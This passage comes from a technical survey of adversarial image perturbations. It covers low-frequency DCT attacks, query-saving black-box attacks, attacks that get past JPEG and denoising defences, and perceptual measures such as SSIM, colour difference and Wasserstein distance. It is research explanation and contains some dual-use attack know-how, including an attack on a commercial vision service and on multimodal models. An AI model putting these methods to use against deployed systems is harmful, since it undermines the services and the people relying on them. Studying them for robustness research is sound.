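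Lowering the peaks makes the perturbation less sparse. To measure how widely a perturbation spreads, Shirian and colleagues divide the square of its L1 size by the square of its L2 size. Ten equal changes give 10, and one dominant change gives a number close to 1. For APGD-L1 on the ImageNet ResNet-50, this measure rose from about 215 without a cap to 1,770 with one, at the same L1 size.

The capped images also scored better on LPIPS and DISTS, two measures that use neural networks to estimate how different two images look. For APGD-L1 on the same network, the median LPIPS distance fell by 68% and the median DISTS distance by 62%. Shirian and colleagues did not test any viewers, and they warn that these scores do not show that people can't see the changes.

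Their cap is also the same everywhere in the image, so Croce and Hein's objection about grass and sky applies to it. This may not matter much at 4/255, since volunteers comparing photographs of faces performed at chance with a budget of that size. But a cap of 32/255 is more than twice the cap that left visible marks in Croce and Hein's photographs.

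## What do low-frequency perturbations gain, and can people see them?

Low-frequency attacks save queries when the attacker can't compute gradients, and they get past some defences that stop fine-grained noise. But their changes can be easier to see than fine noise of the same size.

Whereas the σ-map hides changes in busy texture, a low-frequency attack might slightly brighten one corner of a photograph and darken the opposite one.

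### Rewriting an image as a sum of patterns

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, describes an image by how much it contains of each pattern in a fixed set. A block of 2 by 2 pixels has four patterns. Suppose the top row of the block is 0.9 and 0.5, and the bottom row is 0.4 and 0.2:

| Pattern | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2)/2 | 1.0 |
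| Left minus right | (0.9 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2)/2 | 0.3 |
| Top minus bottom | (0.9 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.2)/2 | 0.4 |
| Chequerboard | (0.9 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2)/2 | 0.1 |

The transform is reversible. Adding the four coefficients and halving the sum recovers the top-left pixel, (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.9, and other combinations of plus and minus signs give the other three. The squares of the pixels and the squares of the coefficients both add up to 1.26, so a perturbation has the same L2 size in either form. Setting the chequerboard coefficient to zero removes the finest pattern and changes the pixels to 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15.

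For an image X of d by d pixels, the coefficient in row m and column n is

V(m, n) = α(m) α(n) Σᵢ Σⱼ X(i, j) cos(π(2i + 1)m/2d) cos(π(2j + 1)n/2d)

where all the indices run from 0 to d − 1, α(0) = √(1/d) and every other α is √(2/d). The pattern for m completes m/2 waves from top to bottom, and the pattern for n completes n/2 waves from left to right. Small values of m and n therefore stand for smooth patterns, whose coefficients sit in the top-left corner of the table V. A colour image has one such table for each channel.

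### Keeping the attack smooth

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) let an attack change only the rd × rd coefficients in that corner, where r is a fraction between 0 and 1. With r = 1/8, the attack can change 28 × 28 = 784 coefficients per channel in a 224 × 224 photograph, or 2,352 across the three channels instead of 150,528. To make smooth random noise, the attacker fills these coefficients with random numbers, sets the others to zero and transforms the result back into pixels.

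A gradient attack can also work on the DCT coefficients. Raising one coefficient adds a little of its pattern to the image. The loss changes at a rate found by multiplying the pattern by the loss gradient at each pixel and adding up the results. The DCT of the gradient gives this sum for every coefficient. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient for the pixels, transform it, drop the high frequencies and transform it back.

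Suppose the four pixels from the earlier FGSM example form a row, with the gradient (0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Its DCT coefficients, from smooth to fine, are 0.10, −0.29, 0.50 and 0.34. Keeping only the first two and transforming back gives (−0.14, −0.03, 0.13, 0.24). The attack now darkens the left of the row and brightens the right, although darkening the first pixel lowers the approximate loss. The gradient's length has fallen from 0.68 to 0.31, so a step of a given L2 size raises the approximate loss by less than half as much as before.

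Taking the sign of this smoothed gradient, as FGSM does, would bring back some of the fine patterns, because (−, −, +, +) jumps abruptly in the middle. A sign-based attack therefore has to filter its perturbation again after taking the sign. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, apply their filter both during and after the optimisation.

### Why smooth noise does more damage

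Guo and colleagues added random noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how often it fooled a ResNet-50 network. For noise of the same L2 size, the success rate was highest at about r = 1/8, which keeps 1/64 of the dimensions, and lowest at r = 1, which is ordinary noise in every pixel.

In a linear approximation, smooth noise can do better than noise spread over all frequencies only if the loss gradient is concentrated at low frequencies, because searching fewer dimensions gives no advantage by itself. If the gradient were spread evenly over all the coefficients, the lowest 1/64 of them would contain 1/64 of its squared length, or 1/8 of its length. Noise confined to those coefficients would have fewer useless directions to go in but only an eighth of the gradient to align with, and the two effects would cancel exactly.

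Guo and colleagues also ran Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack within the smooth subspace, which gives an idea of how concentrated the gradient is. The last column of the table shows the mean squared error as a root-mean-square change, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| r | Coefficients available | Success rate | Mean squared error | Root-mean-square change, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
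| 1 (no restriction) | 150,528 | 100% | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 |

At r = 1/8, the attack still fooled the network on every image, with changes about 1.6 times as large as before. If the gradient had been spread evenly across the coefficients, the changes would have needed to be about eight times as large. By the same linear approximation, about 40% of the gradient's squared length lies in 1/64 of the coefficients, and smooth random noise should move the loss about five times as far as ordinary noise. These are rough estimates, because networks are not linear.

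Guo and colleagues suggest that networks respond strongly to low frequencies because these carry most of the content of natural images. JPEG relies on the same fact when it stores fine detail less precisely.

### Fewer queries

In these figures, restricting the perturbation to low frequencies doesn't help an attacker who can read the gradient, because it only makes the perturbation larger. The restriction can help a lot when the attacker has to guess.

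The boundary attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2017, needs only the network's final label. It starts from a random image that the network gives a wrong label and gradually moves it towards the original photograph. At each step it adds some random noise, moves slightly closer to the photograph, and keeps the new image only if the label is still wrong. Guo and colleagues used smooth noise instead, so fewer steps are rejected and fewer queries are wasted. Their version tries values of r from 1/4 to 1/32 in parallel and repeatedly drops the less successful half.

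On ImageNet the median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128, partly because the noise was smoother. The new version also makes one query per step instead of the ordinary attack's two, because Guo and colleagues fixed the size of its random changes instead of adjusting it during the attack. The median number of steps fell from about 2,010 to 1,128.

The low-frequency attack reduced the number of queries more when the perturbation had to be smaller. To reach an average L2 size of about 7, the ordinary attack needed 14,217 queries on average and the low-frequency version needed 2,926. Counted in steps, the reduction was smaller, from about 7,100 to 2,926.

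Guo and colleagues made the same change to an attack based on natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimates the gradient from the network's scores. The attack queries the network with many copies of the image, each with a slight random alteration, multiplies each alteration by the loss it produced, and averages the results. With smooth alterations at r = 1/2, the median number of queries for targeted attacks fell from 22,389 to 12,444, and the success rate within 100,000 queries rose from 94.7% to 98.6%.

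Later query attacks have adopted the idea with few changes. *GSBAᴷ* (2025) draws its noise from the lowest 9,408 coefficients of a 224 by 224 colour image, or 6.25% of them. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses wavelets, which split an image into a coarse version and several layers of detail, and changes only the coarse version. One of its starting directions is random noise that is strongest at the frequencies where the photograph varies most. *AdvSplat* (2026) attacks models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs. It divides each image into blocks and changes only the lowest DCT coefficients of each block, which leaves few values to choose but still lets the attack treat parts of the picture differently. *RobPI* (2026) describes a search from the lowest frequencies upward, also to save queries.

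An attacker can also reduce the number of choices without using frequencies. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) divides the photograph into compact regions of similar colour. The attack first raises every value by 4/255, then reverses the change in one region and one colour channel at a time. It keeps each reversal that doesn't lower the loss, and moves on to smaller regions once it has tried them all. Across 19 ImageNet networks, most of them hardened, its success rate after 1,000 steps was on average 2.1 percentage points higher than that of the best of four rival attacks. The perturbations are uniform inside each region but change abruptly at its border, so they also contain high frequencies.

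### Surviving JPEG

Some defences remove fine noise from an image before it reaches the network. Guo and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 75 and a reduction to 3 bits per value, which leaves eight brightness levels. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either. The low-frequency version, with no information about which defence was in use, got its average mean squared error down to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries. The median attack on the undefended network reached that error after 1,128 queries, so the defences still greatly increased the number of queries needed.

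Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that lists the concepts it finds in a picture. They counted an attack as successful if it put a new concept at the top of the list with a mean squared error of at most 0.001. In their example, the top concept changed from "dog breed" to "close-up". The perturbation was fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries, whereas the ordinary boundary attack had not found a small enough one after 8,000. This shows that the method can work on a real service, but they give no success rate. "Close-up" could also correctly describe a photograph of a dog, so the new answer may not have been a mistake.

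JPEG compression also matters to people who want to protect their own photographs. In *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022) design perturbations to stop face recognition systems from matching pictures posted online, which websites usually compress. They divided the frequencies into 112 bands and found that JPEG mainly weakened those above about 50. The recognition system depended most on bands 1 to 20, but bands 20 to 40 also contributed noticeably, so a strict low-frequency limit gives up useful patterns that would have survived compression. The researchers make the perturbation on adversarially trained surrogate models, whose gradients contain more low frequencies, instead of filtering it. To include the middle frequencies, they combine two such models, one with weaker adversarial training.

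### Is it the smoothness or the smaller search?

Sharma and colleagues tested whether restricting perturbations to low frequencies works better than other frequency restrictions. They compared four types of mask that keep the same number of DCT coefficients: the lowest, the highest, a middle band, or a random selection of rows and columns. On images of 299 × 299 pixels, the masks kept between 32 × 32 and 256 × 256 coefficients per channel. A 128 × 128 mask keeps about 18% of each channel's coefficients.

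Sharma and colleagues applied the masks to the iterative attack with momentum and tested it on 1,000 images. Untargeted attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, and targeted ones by up to 32/255. They attacked an ordinary ImageNet network, an adversarially trained network, and the four best defences from a competition at the NeurIPS 2017 conference. To test the defences, they put each one's preprocessing in front of the adversarially trained network. One defence removes noise with a trained filter, one randomly resizes and pads the image, one shears, shifts, zooms and rotates it, and one smooths it by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

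The low-frequency mask beat the other three in every setting. All four had search spaces of the same size, so a smaller search space can't explain the difference. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave similar results to the low-frequency mask.

The comparison with an unrestricted attack was less one-sided:

| Target | Low-frequency attack compared with the unrestricted one |
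|---|---|
| Ordinary network, white-box | Worse |
| Ordinary network, transfer from other ordinary networks | No better |
| Hardened network, white-box, one step | Better |
| Hardened network, white-box, ten steps, untargeted | Slightly worse or equal |
| Hardened network with preprocessing, perturbation made on the hardened network alone | Much better |
| Hardened networks, transfer, untargeted | Much better |
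| Hardened networks, transfer, targeted | Both almost always failed |

The preprocessing gave almost no extra protection against smooth perturbations. Even with the winning defence, the trained noise filter, the hardened network did no better than without it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these defences mainly reduced the networks' vulnerability to high-frequency changes. The smooth perturbations worked about as well on hardened networks as on ordinary ones, whereas the unrestricted attack worked much less well on hardened networks.

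This fits with Guo and colleagues' results, even though they attacked an undefended network. Their low-frequency restriction let attackers who were guessing succeed with fewer queries. Sharma and colleagues' attacker has exact gradients for at least one network, and benefits from the restriction only when the target already resists higher-frequency perturbations.

The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10. Sharma and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' hardened network with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps:

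| Coefficients kept per channel | Share of all coefficients | White-box success | Transfer from a hardened network | Transfer from an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 100% | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24 × 24 | 56% | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 25% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 6% | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

Perturbations from an ordinary network added almost nothing, at any frequency, to the 12.9% of test images that the target network misclassifies without an attack. In the white-box test, every reduction in the number of coefficients weakened the attack, though 16 per channel still achieved about half the success of all 1,024. Sharma and colleagues attribute the weakening to image size, because a 32-by-32-pixel picture doesn't contain the wide range of frequencies found in a large photograph.

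### More than low and high

Networks may be most vulnerable somewhere between the smoothest and the finest patterns. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) reports that the most important perturbations lie mostly in the high-frequency parts of the low-frequency bands. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well two models that process both images and text detect faint patterns at different frequencies, then added noise of equal size to one frequency band at a time. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the bands where the models were most sensitive. The noise was random, not optimised, but the result suggests that an attacker could find a model's weak frequencies by measuring which ones it detects best.

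Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, don't choose a frequency band in advance. They build perturbations from Gabor patterns, which are small ripples that fade out away from their centre. A DCT pattern extends over the whole image, but a Gabor pattern also has a position, so an attack can place a ripple of the right width and direction exactly where it has most effect. Kouni and colleagues use more patterns than the image has pixels, which means that the patterns overlap. Their budget has the form

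δᵀMδ ≤ ε²

where the matrix M measures how much of each pattern the perturbation contains and gives less weight to patterns that duplicate others. An ordinary L2 budget treats all directions alike, but this one allows larger changes in some directions than in others.

On average, 74.5% of the perturbations that the new attack made on one ordinary ImageNet network also fooled another. The figure was 33.6% for AutoAttack and 32.8% for a version of PGD that uses Fourier frequencies, both with a budget of 4/255. On hardened ImageNet networks, the figures were 63.4% for the new attack, 30.9% for AutoAttack and 32.1% for the PGD version.

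These differences are large, but the budgets are hard to compare. Kouni and colleagues chose ε so that their set of permitted perturbations has the same volume as the L∞ box. An ellipse can have the same area as a square and still be several times as long in one direction, and an attack can use that direction to make larger changes than the box would allow. AutoAttack is also a weak baseline for transfer, because it is designed to break the specific network it attacks. A comparison with the momentum attack would have been more informative. For visibility, Kouni and colleagues report only SSIM, a computed score of how similar two images are in structure, on example pictures, where their attack scored better than the other two.

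### Invisible at 2/255, visible at 16/255

Guo and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible, but Sharma and colleagues find low-frequency perturbations "indeed perceptible" when the mask keeps 128 × 128 coefficients or fewer, although the content of the pictures stays recognizable. Neither group tested observers, so both statements rest on the researchers' own view of example images.

Most of the disagreement comes from the size of the changes:

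| Low-frequency attack | Root-mean-square change, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner at r = 1/8 (Guo and colleagues) | 2.1 |
| NES (Guo and colleagues) | 4.5 |
| Boundary attack, at the limit for success (Guo and colleagues) | 8.1 |
| Momentum attack, untargeted (Sharma and colleagues) | Up to 16 |

The Carlini–Wagner images are the most plausibly "imperceptible". The boundary attack's median of 1,128 queries applies to perturbations up to four times as large, and an attacker who wants smaller ones needs more queries.

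Sharma and colleagues also say that unrestricted perturbations are imperceptible at 16/255 and even at 32/255. That is doubtful, because viewers in other studies often noticed changes of 16/255. But Sharma and colleagues compared smooth and unrestricted perturbations with the same L∞ budget, and research on human vision gives good reasons to expect the smooth ones to be easier to see.

#### What the eye is good at seeing

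Vision researchers measure sensitivity with faint ripples on a plain background. A ripple's contrast is the difference between its lightest and darkest parts divided by their sum. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the lowest contrast a person can detect. A ripple's frequency is the number of light–dark cycles in one degree of the visual field, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.

Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, asked about 20 people to find a Gabor pattern in one of four quarters of a screen. At medium to high light levels, people were most sensitive to differences in brightness at 1 to 2 cycles per degree, and less sensitive at lower and higher frequencies. At their best, they could reliably detect a contrast of 2% to 3%. Sensitivity to differences in colour was highest at the lowest frequencies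 and fell as frequency increased.

Other measurements give a similar curve but sometimes a lower threshold. The 15 people with normal vision in *The Pattern of Retinal Ganglion Cell Loss* were most sensitive at about 2.2 cycles per degree, where they could detect a contrast of about 0.65%. Pattern size may explain some of the difference. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 studies into one model, in which larger patterns are easier to see, up to a certain size. Wuerger and colleagues' main test showed only about two cycles of each ripple, while a low-frequency perturbation can cover a whole photograph.

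Where an image's frequencies fall on this curve depends on the screen and the viewing distance. At r = 1/8, the finest wave allowed repeats about every 17 pixels, which is 2.4 cycles per degree on a desktop monitor that shows 40 pixels per degree. The attack therefore puts all its changes at or below the frequencies where people see brightness differences best. On the same monitor, noise that alternates from one pixel to the next has 20 cycles per degree, where people are much less sensitive.

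Moving back makes fine noise harder to see but may not hide a smooth ripple. At twice the distance, the same monitor shows 80 pixels per degree. Pixel-by-pixel noise then has 40 cycles per degree, close to the limit of human sight, but a ripple that repeats every 40 pixels only goes from 1 to 2 cycles per degree, which is still near the peak of human sensitivity. Enlarging a picture makes fine noise easier to see because it moves the noise towards the frequencies that people see well.

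#### How much contrast is 2/255?

Converting pixel changes to contrast allows a rough comparison between the budgets and these thresholds. A monitor's light output rises approximately with the pixel value to the power of 2.2, so a ripple on mid-grey that moves each pixel by up to 16 steps in either direction has a contrast of about 27%. This is roughly ten times the threshold that Wuerger and colleagues found, so people should easily see the ripple on a plain sky or wall.

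A single ripple with a root-mean-square change of 2.1 steps moves the brightest and darkest pixels by about 3 steps, for a contrast of about 5%, which is still above the threshold. Someone could therefore notice a change of 2/255 if all of it went into one smooth ripple on a plain background.

Guo and colleagues' perturbations are probably harder to see than this ripple, because the attack can divide the change among 784 patterns per channel, each much fainter. The photograph's texture also helps hide the perturbations, an effect called masking.

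However, colour may make the perturbations easier to see. Guo and colleagues draw the noise for the red, green and blue channels independently, which produces faint coloured patches that they point out in their examples. Wuerger and colleagues' measurements suggest that people can readily see broad patches of colour, although fine colour noise is hard to see.

### Using the eye's limits

Some attacks limit their changes according to what people can see. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) makes a single perturbation that works on many images, and limits each DCT frequency band by the smallest change that people are expected to notice there. This allows larger changes in bands where the eye is less sensitive. The paper reports that this perturbation fooled networks much more often than a universal perturbation without these limits, and was at least as hard to see.

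*Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) states that low-frequency attacks are effective but significantly reduce the image's visual quality. Its own attack changes the DCT coefficients directly and replaces the uniform limit on pixel changes with a limit for each coefficient, based on the smallest change people should be able to notice.

Other attacks avoid low frequencies. *DASH* (2025) describes two: SSAH, which penalises changes to the low-frequency part of the image, and AdvDrop, which removes fine detail that people are not expected to miss. These attacks exploit the frequencies where human vision is weak, but JPEG compression is most likely to alter those same frequencies.

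## How can "hard to see" be written as a mathematical constraint?

No known formula captures everything that people overlook in a picture. Norms measure how much the pixels change, regardless of what the picture shows. Other measures each account for one aspect of vision, such as colour or sensitivity to fine detail. An attack can still make any change that its measure does not count.

### The case against norms

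An attack with a budget treats every image x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε as similar to the original x, where D is usually a norm of the difference. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) conclude that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity, because some images that look like x exceed the budget and some images within the budget don't look like x.

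A change can be hard to see even if its norm is large. Suppose a photograph shows black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Moving it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. This is the largest possible change under any norm, yet the stripes look the same. Sharif and colleagues give two examples from earlier work, a dog and a horse from CIFAR-10 that a network labelled "cat" and "truck" after a small shift and rotation. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 of the range from black to white.

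The horse's tilt is imperceptible only to a viewer who hasn't seen the original image. A one-pixel shift would usually go unnoticed even in a side-by-side comparison.

### A test with 399 people

To test whether a small norm is enough to make two images perceptually similar, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States through an online platform. They thought asking people how similar two images are would be ambiguous, so they asked separate groups what the original and altered images showed. If the groups disagreed, the two versions couldn't be perceptually similar. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images.

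One group saw unaltered images, and another saw ordinary adversarial examples. A third group saw images that the researchers had altered to mislead people as well as the network, while keeping the norm about the same. For the MNIST digits, a member of the team made these changes by hand in a photo editor, watching the network's output and changing as few pixels as possible. The edits changed an average of 4.48% of the pixels, or about 35 of 784, compared with 4.90% for JSMA, the ordinary attack.

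The table shows how often people gave the correct label:

| Norm and images | Size of the change | Originals | Ordinary adversarial examples | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | About 4.5–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Changing a few dozen pixels was enough to turn one digit into another, and people were confident about the new digit (4.19 on a five-point scale). An L0 limit of this size therefore doesn't even guarantee that the true label stays the same.

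Sharif and colleagues stress that they do not claim published adversarial examples are visible. Their third group of images shows what a bound permits, but most attacks do not search for such images.

The two CIFAR-10 bounds are also very loose. An L2 size of 6 is a root-mean-square change of about 28 of the 255 steps, and an L∞ size of 0.1 is about 25 steps, three times the budget that Mądry and colleagues used. Sharif and colleagues took 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues, who applied it to preprocessed values. On raw values it would be roughly 0.05. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about budgets of a few steps. Sharif and colleagues accept that it might be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds, but add that ordinary attacks might then fail too.

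Whatever the exact threshold, the L2 norm leaves out something that strongly affects how well people recognise images. When two sets of CIFAR-10 images had perturbations of exactly the same L2 size, people labelled 89% of one set correctly but only 57% of the other.

### Why researchers still use norms

Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that norms are easy to compute and to study mathematically. Shirian and colleagues say norms are the convention because they let researchers compare attacks and models reproducibly. For example, if two papers both report robust accuracy at 8/255, the attacks in both were at least limited to the same set of perturbations.

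Norms also make it possible to prove that some images are safe from attack. The linear score in the earlier four-pixel example has weights (0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 0.4). If no pixel can change by more than 0.1, the score can't move by more than 0.12, so an image that scores 0.15 is safe from every perturbation in the budget, including those that no attack has tried. Researchers extend this argument to neural networks by bounding how far each layer's output can move.

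Which norm to use depends on the images. Goodfellow shows a handwritten 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 pixels, with an L2 distance of 4.86. Changing every pixel of the 3 by 0.25 leaves it readable, but that perturbation has an L0 size of 784 and an L2 size of 7. The 7 is therefore closer to the 3 than the noisy 3 is under both L0 and L2. L∞ ranks them correctly, because the noise has an L∞ size of 0.25 and the 7 is at a distance of 1. This is a good argument for L∞ on images that are nearly black and white, but it is about whether a change alters the label, not whether people can see it. Tanay and Griffin call the choice of L∞ reasonable but arbitrary, since people also respond to the number of pixels that change.

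Varying the threshold is one way to address part of the criticism while keeping norms. Sharif and colleagues suggest setting it separately for each image, which would require an automatic method for choosing it. Croce and Hein's σ-map sets a separate limit for each pixel.

### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and colleagues published in 2004, compares two images one small window at a time. For matching windows x and y, it is

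SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

where μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by values near zero. The terms with μ compare brightness, and the terms with σ compare the pattern of light and dark. Identical windows score 1, the lowest possible score is −1, and the score for the whole image is the average over its windows.

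SSIM accounts for the way texture hides noise. Suppose an attack adds noise that has a standard deviation of 0.02 (about five steps of 1/255), is uncorrelated with the image and leaves the average brightness unchanged. With the usual C₂ of 0.0009, a perfectly flat window scores 0.0009/0.0013, or about 0.69. A textured window with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.0209/0.0213, or about 0.98, even though the L2 size of the noise is the same in both windows.

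The CIFAR-10 images in the test with 399 people came from attacks that used SSIM. For the L2 images, Sharif and colleagues started from a picture at a distance of 6 from the original but with a high SSIM, then followed the gradient towards a wrong label, rescaling the perturbation to a size of 6 after every step. They made the images meant to mislead people in the same way, but started from a picture with a low SSIM. For L∞, they raised or lowered the SSIM after each step of PGD. The gaps between 89% and 57%, and between 79% and 36%, are therefore evidence from people that SSIM captures something the norms leave out. But people only had to recognise the object, which is easier than spotting a change.

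SSIM also gives low scores to some pairs of images that look alike and high scores to some that look different. Shifting the one-pixel stripes turns the pattern into its opposite, so the score falls to almost −1. The tilted horse scores 0.36. In another of Sharif and colleagues' examples, pictures of two different animals score 0.89, while one of them scores only 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself. They also swapped the faces of two actors, and the resulting image scored 0.95 against the original, while a noisy copy of the original scored 0.87.

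### Colour difference

Equal steps in red, green and blue don't look equally large. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) demonstrates this with a bright green patch, where noise of up to 15 steps is visible in the green channel but not in the blue.

They measure changes with CIEDE2000, a formula from the International Commission on Illumination. It describes each colour by its lightness L, its chroma C (how vivid it is) and its hue H, and combines the differences:

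ΔE = √((ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R · (ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H))

The weights S and R depend on the colours and come from large studies of human viewers. In a common reading of the scale, given in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a ΔE below 1 is imperceptible, 1 to 2 is visible on close examination, and 2 to 10 is visible at a glance. For mid-grey, a ΔE of 1 is between two and three of the 255 brightness steps, so a uniform change of 8 steps gives a ΔE of about 3.

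Zhao and colleagues built two attacks on this measure. PerC-C&W takes Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and replaces the L2 size with the total colour difference:

minimise ‖ΔE(x, x′)‖₂ + λ · f(x′)

The norm is taken over the ΔE values of all pixels, f measures how far the image is from the wrong label, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Finding a good λ for each image takes a long search, so a faster attack, PerC-AL, alternates between the two aims. It steps towards a wrong answer while the network still classifies the image correctly, and reduces the colour difference once the network misclassifies it. It rounds the image to 8 bits each time and returns the successful image with the smallest total colour difference.

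On 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, both versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack always fooled Inception v3:

| Search effort | Attack | L2 size | Largest change, in steps of 1/255 | Total colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner | 1.32 | 8.84 | 159.85 |
| 3 × 100 steps | PerC-C&W | 2.77 | 14.29 | 150.44 |
| 9 × 1,000 steps | Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 |
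| 9 × 1,000 steps | PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 |

With enough steps, the colour-based attack changes the pixel values more but produces a much smaller colour difference. It has almost no advantage when it takes only a few steps. A supplementary table for a second set of runs shows the same pattern, with the colour difference falling from 54.17 to 33.00 after the longest search.

Dividing the totals by 299, the square root of the number of pixels, gives a root-mean-square ΔE per pixel of about 0.38 for the ordinary attack and 0.23 for the colour-based one. Both are well below 1, so on this scale the change to a typical pixel was invisible even with the ordinary attack, although some pixels changed far more. Zhao and colleagues concede that the difference between the attacks may be slight when perturbations are small. They see the main benefit in attacks that aim for high confidence and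 therefore need larger changes.

The colour-based attack can hide changes in some places that the σ-map rules out. Methods that hide changes in texture have trouble with smooth regions such as sky, but noise in a suitable colour channel can be invisible in a smooth area of saturated colour. Zhao and colleagues also combine the two approaches.

*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) finds that CIEDE2000 takes a lot of computation to optimise, because it is not an ordinary norm in any colour space, and uses the simpler CIELAB distance instead. Zhao and colleagues consider that distance less faithful to human vision. Both formulas score each pixel separately, so a change to a pixel has the same ΔE whether it is part of a broad tint or of fine noise, although people see the two very differently.

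### The cost of moving brightness

Wasserstein distance treats an image as a pile of brightness and measures the least work needed to rearrange it into another image. If Pᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and cᵢⱼ is the distance between those pixels, then

W(x, x′) = minimum of Σ Pᵢⱼcᵢⱼ

over all ways of moving the brightness that start with x and end with x′. The images are usually scaled so that their total brightness is 1. Moving a single white dot by one pixel then costs 1, and moving it by ten pixels costs 10. The L2 distance is the same for both moves, because in each case one pixel goes dark and another lights up.

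The Wasserstein distance reflects people's tolerance of small shifts and distortions. In 2019, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter used it to build an attack that works like PGD, but after each gradient step moves the image to approximately the nearest point within a set Wasserstein distance of the original. They reported that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 3% with a limit of 0.1, enough to move a tenth of the brightness by one pixel. This result measures the attack's strength but doesn't show what viewers would notice.

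Wasserstein distance ranks small shifts sensibly, but shifting a whole picture by just one pixel still gives a distance of about 1, ten times the attack's limit. The attack instead makes many local rearrangements. The distance doesn't depend on where these happen, so smearing brightness across a clear sky counts as much as doing the same in grass. Zhao and colleagues list both SSIM and Wasserstein distance among the measures that have difficulty with smooth regions.

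### Frequency limits

Fine patterns are generally harder to see than smooth ones of the same magnitude, which suggests constraining the frequencies a perturbation may contain. In one example from *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, low-frequency noise appeared as false colours on the ground, while middle- and high-frequency noise produced fainter textures.

Avoiding the smooth patterns does not necessarily make an attack much less successful. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked models that process images and text, using PGD with a budget of 8/255 on 400 samples. Attacks confined to low frequencies succeeded on 79% of the samples, and attacks confined to high frequencies succeeded on 82%.

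#### Dropping detail

Duan and colleagues (2021), in *AdvDrop*, remove information from the image instead of adding noise. The attack works much like JPEG compression. It rewrites the image in DCT coefficients and rounds each coefficient V to a multiple of a step q:

V′ = q · round(V/q)

JPEG uses fixed steps, whereas AdvDrop adjusts them, within a limit, until the rounding errors cause the network to misclassify the image. The 2 by 2 block from the earlier DCT example had the coefficients 1.0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. Rounding them to the nearest multiple of 0.25 gives 1.0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0. This removes the chequerboard pattern and changes the pixels from 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125.

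As the example shows, rounding also alters the coefficients it doesn't remove, so an attack that only drops detail can still change the smooth part of a picture.

#### Penalising smooth changes

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, penalise changes to the smooth part directly. Their attack, SSAH, uses wavelets to split off the low-frequency part of an image, φ(x), and adds a penalty for altering it:

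D(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁

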